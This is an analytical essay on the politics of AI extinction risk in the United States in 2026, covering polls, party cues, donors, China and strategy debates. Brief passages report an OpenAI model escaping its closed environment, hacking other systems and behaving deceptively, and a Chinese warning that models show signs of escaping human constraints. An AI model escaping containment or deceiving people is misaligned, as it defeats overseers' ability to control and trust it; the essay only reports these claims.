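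Whatever Amodei believes, his distinction is a good one, and it closely matches the one between the doctor on the plane and a ruler. When an AI designs a drug, people have chosen the goal, and they can test the drug and refuse to take it. A government chooses between goals, decides who bears the costs, and forces people who disagree to comply. An AI that drives a car is doing a task, but a law that bans human drivers because AI is safer is an act of government, even if the evidence for it is excellent. By the same standard, AI would govern the economy in Amodei's essay if it decided what deserved a reward, but not if it calculated payments under rules that people had chosen and could change.

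An AI could well show that it is good at particular tasks, since anyone can count crashes or cured patients. That record wouldn't show that it had the right values, for the reason Viehoff gives. Estlund's argument explains why even having better values wouldn't give it the right to rule. It could still advise everyone, and a legislature could give it limited powers, as it does with a central bank.

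The distinction is harder to keep when there are many tasks or when one of them is building more powerful AI. Writing software is a task, but Amodei himself warned that AI systems could develop their successors faster than people can control or adapt to them. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A parliament could then keep all its formal powers but have no practical choice but to approve what the systems recommend. So it matters whether people can still understand a recommendation well enough to reject it, and whether they could manage without the system if they did.

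A democracy might also vote to let AI govern, which would be an unusually bold delegation of power if the next parliament could reverse it. If no later parliament could, one electorate would have decided for every later one, and probably for the citizens of every other country too. A majority's right to make laws has always come with the next majority's right to repeal them, and it is hard to see what could give any majority the right to abolish that right of repeal.

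## How a catastrophe becomes a party issue

In most democracies, parties assemble the majorities that pass and repeal laws, so people who want protection from a catastrophe usually have to get it through a party. A party can force officials to deal with a danger they have ignored. But voters who hear about the danger mainly from politicians may start to judge it by who is talking about it. Political scientists call it politicisation when parties or movements begin to contest a question. Polarisation, a widening gap between the views of opposed groups, often follows but doesn't have to.

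### Four triggers

A new issue starts without party positions. Knowing where Republicans and Democrats stand on abortion doesn't tell you where they should stand on software that scores job interviews. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how American state legislatures dealt with AI between 2019 and 2022, when it was still new to them. They identify four things that can trigger a partisan split:

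- The definition of the problem. Both parties may worry that nobody can see how a program reaches its decisions, but they divide once the worry is racial injustice.
- The policy tool. A duty to tell people about the software causes less conflict than formal regulation by the state.
- The people who take part. Academic witnesses may reassure both parties, whereas a fight between business associations and civil rights groups shows each party which side to join.
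- The policy area. Criminal justice, insurance and education each have their own lobbyists and old quarrels, and a new issue can inherit the quarrels of the area it joins.

AI could fall under many policy areas, so its advocates could look for one that the parties weren't already fighting over. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of the respondents, 96% wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats, so the 67% could easily be off by 14 points, and legislators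 who answer an email about AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

The gap between the parties also varied by policy area. About half of the Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For driverless cars, the figures were 28% and 31%.

### A bill about bail in Idaho

Jacobson and colleagues also traced four debates over laws that passed. In 2019 Idaho considered HB 118, a bill about software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could let racial bias into the courts, and the bill required proof that any such tool was free of bias. Representative Hartgen denied that the bias existed. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys also opposed the bill, because he thought the existing bail system was unfair to poor people and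 that worrying about a theoretical flaw in the software would delay reform.

The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed the argument, saying the main problem was that nobody could know how much weight the software gave each factor. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, told the committee that transparency was the bill's central issue, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. His industry had a financial motive, because it loses business when courts release people without bail. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested when a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. The debate was shifting from crime to the government's use of computers.

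The bill narrowly got out of committee. Legislators then dropped the requirement to prove that the tools were unbiased and kept a requirement to open the documents behind them to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously. Supporters had changed the problem, the tool and the policy area, and they had an unusual mix of allies, but to reach consensus they gave up their original demand.

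Two bills in Colorado show that a strong measure needn't divide the parties more than a weak one. A 2021 bill required insurers to test their own pricing systems for discrimination, but included no enforcement. Ten insurance associations opposed it, and 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, a tougher bill paused police and public school purchases of new facial recognition systems. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it.

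The two bills differed in their problem, witnesses and policy area, so comparing them can't show which trigger mattered most. The study also left out bills that failed, where partisan conflict may have been worst, and none of the four laws concerned extinction. Its most useful warning for existential risk is that two parties can agree on a mild measure because one sees it as a first step and the other hopes it will prevent further steps, which Jacobson and colleagues call pseudo-consensus.

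### Following a party

Once parties take positions, their supporters can use party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leader stands, as a shortcut. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested their effect in *Party over Policy* (2003). Liberal and conservative students read about a welfare programme that was either generous, paying a family with one child about $800 a month, or harsh, paying $250. When the description mentioned no party, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. When it named the party that supported the programme, students followed their party almost regardless of the content, even if that meant liberals supporting the harsh programme or conservatives the generous one. They still believed they had judged the programme on its details.

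In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. They could do this truthfully because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, especially those who knew little about politics.

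Party cues don't always influence people more than a policy's content does. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the political scientist John Bullock gave people the parties' positions on a policy and a fuller description of it, and the description affected their opinions at least as much as the cues. All three studies asked whether people supported a policy, not whether they believed a fact. Still, following a party is a reasonable way for busy people to decide about something they can't check, and hardly any voter can check the probability that AI will cause extinction. If the parties send clear cues on this issue, we should therefore expect those cues to have a strong effect.

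### Rejecting a problem because of its remedy

People can also come to doubt a danger because they dislike a proposed remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion in their 2014 paper of that name. In one experiment, Americans read the same scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, along with one of two remedies. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the statement when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation. The remedy made little difference to Democrats, who had no such objection to regulation.

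In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down how common violent break-ins were when the suggested remedy was looser gun laws, so solution aversion isn't confined to Republicans. The remedy has no bearing on how fast the planet warms or how often burglars turn violent. But it may hint at who made the claim and why, and someone who distrusts that person may not be foolish to take the remedy into account.

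The danger from AI seems prone to this effect. If AI could kill everyone, the obvious remedies include heavy regulation, a halt to development and an international treaty, all of which many conservatives dislike for other reasons. Some liberals might similarly doubt the danger if the only proposed remedy were to give the military control of AI laboratories.

### What happened to climate change

American politicians did not always divide over global warming by party. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect", and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention. For decades the polling company Gallup has asked Americans when they expect the effects of global warming to begin. Rounded to the nearest ten per cent, these are the shares who answered that the effects had already begun:

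| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 50% | 50% |
| 2001 | 60% | 50% |
| 2010 | 70% | 30% |
| 2021 | 80% | 30% |

In late 1997 Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, which would have limited American emissions. Democrats in Congress later proposed carbon taxes and tradable emission permits. All four triggers were then present: an environmental problem that Democrats already saw as their issue, proposals that would raise fuel prices, environmental groups opposing the coal and oil industries, and a policy area in which people had argued about regulation for decades.

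The usual explanation for Republican voters' doubts about climate science is that fossil fuel companies and Republican leaders encouraged them. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula offer another in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). They analysed three decades of American news coverage and found that it prominently featured Democratic politicians' messages about climate change, and that Republican scepticism tended to grow in response. If they are right, a politician can turn the other party's voters against a warning by repeating it. Republicans might still have become less concerned if Democrats had kept quiet, because some people would have opposed expensive remedies anyway.

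Until 2010, the gap between the parties widened because Democrats became more likely to believe that warming had begun and Republicans became less likely to. After 2010, it widened because Democrats alone moved, towards what scientists were saying. So the gap can widen without both parties drifting away from the evidence.

### The gap over AI before September

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share of liberals had risen to 61% while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%, leaving a gap of 17 points.

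The gap seems to predate Trump's remark on 14 September that fears of AI destroying humanity were a "hoax". YouGov's figures were online by 15 September, so its interviews must have ended at most a day after he spoke. An earlier YouGov poll suggests that the difference already existed between 18 February and 1 March 2026, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were worried that "a technology" would end the human race. That question wasn't specifically about AI, and Democrats are not the same people as liberals, so the two surveys don't form a trend.

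Earlier cues could have contributed. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Jacobson and colleagues cite the speech as a sign of change, along with the removal of "safety" from the name of the federal AI Safety Institute. But conservatives' worry didn't fall, as it should have if they had simply followed those cues. Perhaps the news made everyone more worried while Republican leaders reassured their own side. We would see these figures if the news added 19 points to both groups and cues took 20 points off the conservatives. Or liberals may have become suspicious of AI because a president they dislike was promoting it. Group polarisation may also have widened the gap. We can't distinguish between these explanations using two surveys three years apart.

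### From the industry's warning to Trump's task force

By mid-September, the companies themselves were issuing warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who had called for slower development of advanced AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that industry leaders wanted government regulation to have time to catch up.

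People had reasons to doubt the AI leaders' warnings. A slowdown might suit companies that were already ahead, and saying that your product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. In a Politico poll described by The Express Tribune, about half of Americans thought AI leaders meant their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The timing could also look suspicious, because the election was seven weeks away and, on the day it published that article, The Express Tribune also carried a report that OpenAI was considering a $1.2 trillion funding round. None of this affects whether the warnings were true, but voters who can't assess the danger themselves have to decide whether to trust the people describing it.

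The president's position changed several times in the next two months. Trump first replied by calling AI risks a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). He also opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

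Republicans who wanted to follow their leader therefore had conflicting cues. On 14 September the loyal position was that the danger was invented, but three weeks later the government had a task force for it. Putting the director of national intelligence in charge also made AI a national security issue, and Republicans are usually more comfortable with national security than with environmental or consumer regulation. Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that Trump could make Republicans either more or less worried about AI.

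Other Republican politicians had already taken different positions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the White House and much of the industry supported the ban. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, later proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control.

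### Belief in the danger, support for rules, and slowing down

The autumn polls look contradictory unless we separate three opinions about AI: that it could destroy humanity, that the government should regulate it, and that its development should slow down. Someone can hold any one of these without holding the others.

The size of the party gap in belief depends heavily on the answers that pollsters offered. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for the Politico poll between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune reports that about 63% of them saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Trump. But 26 of those 63 points came from people who chose "moderate", the mildest answer that counted. The parties were much further apart a few days later, when YouGov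 let people call the risks of AI "very serious". *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans chose that answer. The question covered all the risks of AI, so some of those Democrats may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gives no sign that the "hoax" remark had reassured the country. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, though, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and only 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

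Support for rules was much broader. Quinnipiac found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to set guardrails, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high government priority. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that the shares were similar in both parties. Trump voters also wanted some regulation. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four preferred strict rules or broad principles.

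"Guardrails" may be this issue's version of the Idaho bill. One supporter may imagine a label on a chatbot, and another a licence for every large training run. The 86% figure is more informative because Quinnipiac mentioned a delay, but it didn't specify how long the delay might be or who would write the standards.

People disagreed more about speed. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast. Among Republicans the figure was 54%, ten days after their party's leader had called the gravest fear about AI a hoax. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered more options, about 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety,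 and 47% wanted them to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported in its headline that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The table compares the questions for which the pollsters broke the answers down by party, vote or ideology.

| Question | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, 13–15 September) | 70% | 60% |
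| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, by 15 September) | 61% | 44% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, 18–21 September) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, 24–28 September) | 76% | 54% |
| AI is good enough and companies should pause (Politico, 13–15 September) | 58% | 44% |

Democrats are more worried on every line, by 10 to 24 points, which is well below the gap of about 50 points on climate change. We can't measure the effect of Trump's remark from these figures because no two of these polls asked the same question before and after it.

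### Why China matters so much

The parties' priorities differ most when other countries are involved. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. In AP-NORC's poll, Republicans were more inclined to stress economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more inclined to stress the environment. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that Americans as a whole were split over whether the country should slow down if that meant falling behind. Republicans and Democrats who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to pause AI development.

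The argument about China is serious. Suppose a pause would halve the chance that an American company causes a catastrophe, but would let a Chinese company take the lead with the same chance of causing one. The pause would then have gained nothing for safety. The argument fails if China would pause too, if the American lead is long enough to use some of it for safety work, or if China relies on American research to keep up. Voters can't easily check whether any of these conditions holds.

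Some polling suggests that voters would accept the risk of falling behind China in exchange for stricter AI regulation. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters conducted in April by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question included a warning that the United States might lose its lead as a result. Swartz names Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, as people who argue that regulation would have this effect. A single survey question can't reproduce a campaign in which one side repeats its warning about China for months, and voters would find it harder to accept losing the lead if they saw it happening.

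Focus groups give a better idea of how people reason about this. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about each message as they heard it. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, yet most of those men supported a binding international agreement. They objected to restraint only when it was one-sided.

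### Whom conservatives believed

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, also tried different messengers. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. This is called the Hugging Face incident, after an AI company among the model's targets. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer thought the future dangers implausible.

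The groups were small, and the August script had other changes too, so the incident may not fully explain the reaction. But the reaction fits the availability heuristic, since participants now had an example to think of. It also complicates the account of the four triggers. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the people to listen to. Yet when company heads asked for a slowdown, conservative voters were the ones who didn't trust them. Republicans may respect businesses that complain about regulation and be suspicious of ones that ask for it, or they may simply dislike technology executives. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

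Solution aversion appeared in the focus groups in a mild form. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy, but they grudgingly accepted specific measures: government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, a way to switch systems off in a crisis, and stronger export controls on chips. Participants supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate might therefore get these measures into law without winning the argument about extinction, much as the Idaho bill's supporters succeeded without winning the argument about racial bias. That wouldn't work for a long pause, which makes little sense to someone who doesn't believe in the danger.

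Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation but doubted that Democrats would do a better job, although they might "tout it". Voters like this have no party to follow on AI, which leaves them some room to judge the arguments on their merits.

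### Money, salience and the midterms

Politicians respond to what voters care about most. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue relative to others its salience, and AI's salience was low when The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 voters in late May and early June 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

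Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district, and 6% of them, or 18,000, put AI among their top two issues. If all 18,000 vote based on AI and two-thirds of them want strict rules, a candidate who supports strict rules gains 12,000 votes and loses 6,000. The net gain of 6,000 is 2% of the vote, which is enough to decide a close race but wouldn't matter in most others. In reality, many of the 18,000 would vote on their other top issue, or would be thinking about jobs or data centres when they said AI.

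When voters pay little attention to an issue, donors can matter more than public opinion. The best-known AI donors worked through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Both networks set up separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. This kept AI from becoming one party's cause, because each network had a reason to want allies in both parties.

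Political advertisements funded by the AI industry don't necessarily mention AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. One early advertisement against him was about his former job at the software company Palantir and the company's work for immigration enforcement, a subject more likely to anger Democratic voters in Manhattan than AI regulation. Voters who turned against him because of it would not have been expressing a view on extinction risk.

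This is one reason to be careful about reading the midterm elections of 3 November as a verdict on AI. Midterms usually go against the president's party, and voters were also judging prices, immigration and the president himself. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races, but people oppose data centres because of noise, water and electricity bills as well as fear of what AI might do. A win for a candidate who favours AI safety shows that a candidate could hold that position and still win in that district. To learn whether the position gained or lost votes, we would need to compare many candidates who differed on AI and were otherwise alike.

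Election results can influence politicians even when they read more into them than the evidence supports. If an expensive campaign against a legislator appears to end that person's career, others may avoid the subject. If the legislator wins, they may decide that such spending is less of a threat than it seemed.

### A warning from China's ruling party

In China, a warning about extinction can't become a contest between parties because only the Communist Party has power. In November 2026, the party's journal of theory, *Qiushi*, published such a warning. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that advanced AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the forum post *Trump on superintelligence*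 (LessWrong, November 2026), called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

An essay in *Qiushi* is also a party cue, but its main audience is officials, who read the journal to learn which ideas the party approves. They have no rival party whose support for the warning might make them doubt it, but their agreement is hard to interpret. An official who repeats the warning may believe it or may only be following the party line, and one who doubts it has good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders also can't tell from one essay how many of the country's leaders share its view or what they would give up to act on it.

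On 3 November, the day Americans voted, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Chinese companies were still competing to build more capable models. Americans who feared losing the race could cite that competition, while those who hoped for a treaty could cite *Qiushi*.

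## Arguments for and against making existential risk a political issue

By the autumn of 2026, neither American party had made AI extinction risk its own issue, so people who feared a catastrophe could still choose a strategy. Nearly all of them wanted legislators to act. Some hoped to achieve this through party competition, with candidates campaigning on the danger and opponents running against them. Others thought party competition would ruin the chance of a lasting law.

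### Keeping the parties out

*Politics is the Mind-Killer* supports avoiding party politics less than its title suggests, though people who want to avoid it often quote the essay. The essay is mostly advice to writers about choosing examples. Yudkowsky criticizes a puzzle from AI research in which all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. He complains that the example distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome, and he recommends Louis XVI for anyone who needs a political example. He also says he isn't arguing that people should be apolitical. Writers can't follow his advice by choosing a safer example when the topic is a law, because politics is then the subject itself.

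The essay's concern about taking sides still applies. A party that has promised to prevent extinction has a motive to keep quoting a 25% risk after new evidence has lowered the estimate to 2%, and its opponents have a motive to keep saying the risk is zero. But a small group of like-minded specialists can also persuade each other of an extreme view, and fewer outsiders will check their reasoning. Keeping parties out protects the quality of the debate only if the specialists' private discussion is better than a public one would be.

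Hanson gave a more practical reason in *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007), the source of the advice to pull the rope sideways. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal had shown that a single left–right dimension accounts for about 85% of the variation in congressional votes. Hanson pictures the parties as teams pulling a rope along that dimension, over questions such as whether to raise or lower taxes. One more person on either team makes little difference, and probably has no better idea than anyone else which team is right. But policy can change in thousands of other directions in which nobody is pulling. Requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences might be one of them.

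Hanson admits that people who pull sideways find it harder to win support or attention, and that both teams may suspect them of disloyalty. The bigger problem is that his advice assumes nobody will resist. That is reasonable for DNA screening, but strict limits on AI are part of the dispute over more or less regulation, and the industry's super PACs already oppose them. *Pulling the Rope Sideways* describes a test of the metaphor with a real rope, in which some forum users joked that they should just pick a side after finding that a sideways pull worked about as well as an ordinary one.

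If existential risk became a partisan issue, advocates could also lose the support of half the legislature. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee (2019) examined votes on the laws Congress passed between 1973 and 2016 and found that even landmark laws usually had substantial support from both parties. Lawmaking was nearly as bipartisan at the end of the period as at the beginning, although the parties had become far more hostile. The University of Maryland's summary in Maryland Today describes laws passed on party-line votes, such as the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the tax cuts of 2017, as exceptions.

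However, Curry and Lee also traced 254 measures that majority parties prioritized between 1985 and 2016. The parties often failed to pass them. When they succeeded, they had usually won over most of the other party in at least one chamber, along with one or more of its top leaders. A measure can therefore begin as one party's promise and still pass with votes from both. Advocates lose the other party's support only if that party makes opposing the measure part of what it stands for.

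### What happens after the next election

If one party passes a safety law without the other's support, its opponents may repeal it as soon as they return to power. The political scientist David Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that this kind of political turnover was a main cause of agency closures.

Programmes seem to be safer than agencies. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, Congress had a 4% to 5% chance each year of altering or ending a programme less than ten years old, and a 1% chance of ending it. The risk rose when control of Congress changed hands and fell after about a decade. At 1% a year, about 11% of programmes would end within 12 years.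 But this is an average that includes many programmes nobody wanted to end, so a law that one party had campaigned against would probably do worse.

Outright repeal is hard even for a determined majority. Ragusa and Nate Birkhead studied 60 years of bills and found that repeals were the type least likely to pass (Ragusa, *Undoing Past Policies*, 2025). One reason is that legislators can trade concessions to build a majority for a new law, while a repeal offers them only a return to the old rules. Repeals succeed most often when a united party takes power after a long time in opposition, as the Republicans did in 1995, and usually within ten years of the original law. In 2017 Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, and had promised for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, but they managed only to cut the penalty for not having insurance to zero.

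But Ragusa points out that a hostile government can weaken a law without repealing it, by rewriting regulations, cutting staff or withholding money. Policies that never went through Congress are even easier to undo. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

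A law's survival also depends heavily on whether people would miss it. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has lasted since 1965 partly because its beneficiaries defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how confident President Johnson was that older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits. A safeguard against extinction has no such group behind it, because people can't tell when it has saved their lives.

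### Safeguards without defenders

This is also the best argument for politicising the issue. Suppose a safeguard is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, or $34 billion in total, and costs ten companies $1 billion each, or $10 billion in total. Few people will write a letter for $100, but every company has a reason to spend hundreds of millions on lobbyists. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in 1965. Parties and elections are one of the few ways round it, because a voter can support the safeguard with almost no effort, and a party that wants those votes has a reason to do the organising.

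The same distribution of gains and losses makes a safeguard unusually easy to repeal. Ragusa argues that welfare programmes survive because repeal would hurt a few people badly and help everyone else only slightly. Repealing a limit on AI would instead help a few people a lot and hurt everyone else slightly. Advocates could try to create groups with a reason to defend the limit, for example by writing rules that give work to independent testing firms and insurers, or that are expensive to prepare for but cheap to keep following. A company that has already paid for a secure data centre may oppose repeal because it would then have to compete with companies that haven't.

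Many lasting policies began with one party. Democrats proposed Social Security and Medicare, and many Republicans eventually voted for them. In Britain, the Conservatives voted in 1946 against the bill that created the National Health Service, but kept the service when they returned to power in 1951. These policies soon gave millions of people benefits they would notice losing, so they are a better precedent for pandemic vaccines than for a limit on AI research, whose benefits would be harder to notice.

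### One cause or many

Advocates who enter politics have to decide what else to talk about. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026) imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, so people will wonder whether the threat is real. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since its advocates ask governments to control chips and sign treaties with rivals. It objects to "hobby politics", meaning opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East that make the movement less credible to people who disagree.

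It proposes three rules:

- Safety organisations take no position on anything except AI safety, and endorse candidates only for reasons connected with it.
- The more public a person's role, the more they keep their other causes to themselves.
- The movement deliberately cultivates champions in both parties.

The rules are easy to follow, and the third fits Curry and Lee's finding that successful measures usually have support from a leader of the other party. It is less clear whether the first two would prevent polarisation. The essay draws its lesson from climate change and gives three reasons for what went wrong: the remedies threatened rich industries, they resembled things the left already wanted, and activists took positions on every other cause. Staying silent about housing would address only the last of these reasons.

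One reader objected that the movement was wrong to avoid the left, whose distrust of big companies might have stopped safety researchers from joining AI developers and helping them race. The reply was that much of the left thinks AI is a scam or worries mainly about present harms, while several prominent Republicans are seriously concerned. Another reader noted that many people in AI safety don't see their other causes as hobbies. They think all of these problems stem from the failure of governments and companies to cooperate, so a rule against second causes would require them to hide that belief.

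A broad coalition would go against the purpose of the rules, though perhaps not their wording. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues for joining forces with people who are angry about lost jobs, surveillance, data centres and chatbots that harm children. In a 2025 poll, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. At most a couple of hundred people attended a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never have more power than the industry's money unless it allies with larger groups.

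The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop existential risk. Child safety bills and moratoriums on data centres attract public support, but they may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators who have voted for a child safety bill can also tell voters that they have dealt with the AI problem. Leicht thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could lose both.

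Campaigners can choose partners by considering what each partner's preferred law would do. A rule requiring independent testing of powerful models before release can help both people who fear fraud and people who fear extinction. A local ban on data centres does little to reduce the risk of extinction if the company builds the centre in another state.

Soares and Yudkowsky reject the gradual approach. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on their book's website, argues that society doesn't have years to move gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence, and that colleagues who pressed officials about bioterrorism instead have achieved little. This is a fair criticism of a strategy that many people have tried for years, but blunter warnings about extinction hadn't produced a strict law either.

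### Yudkowsky's case for law

In April 2026, the month someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He proposes an international treaty to halt AI development before it produces superintelligence. Governments would move the specialised chips needed to train and run large models into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

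He wants a treaty because he thinks the reach of a danger should determine who handles it. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, they can settle it with the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban in one place protects nobody. He also denies that a partial shutdown would bring partial safety. Closing one coal plant keeps some carbon out of the air, but shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay the same catastrophe, and by less than 5%.

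Yudkowsky accepts that law rests on force, but he thinks lawful force differs from other force because people can predict it and so avoid it. He therefore wants the treaty's members to state in advance what they would do. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, for example, they should first tell it to shut the centre down, and destroy it with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. He cites Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 as leaders who may have started wars because they misread vague warnings.

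Some object that such a ban would need a world tyranny. He answers that people once said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Treaties and inspections have slowed that spread a good deal without a world tyranny. The comparison is encouraging, but supervising chips works only while dangerous systems need a great many of them. The treaty's members would also enforce it against countries that never agreed to it, which raises the question of who has the right to decide for everyone.

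Some of Yudkowsky's opponents say that anyone who believes AI will kill everyone must favour violence against the people building it. He replies that violence wouldn't work. If someone harmed an executive, the company would appoint another, and if a company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had planned to use. He adds that attacks frighten the public and discredit the cause. He compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the child however certain the parent was of the diagnosis.

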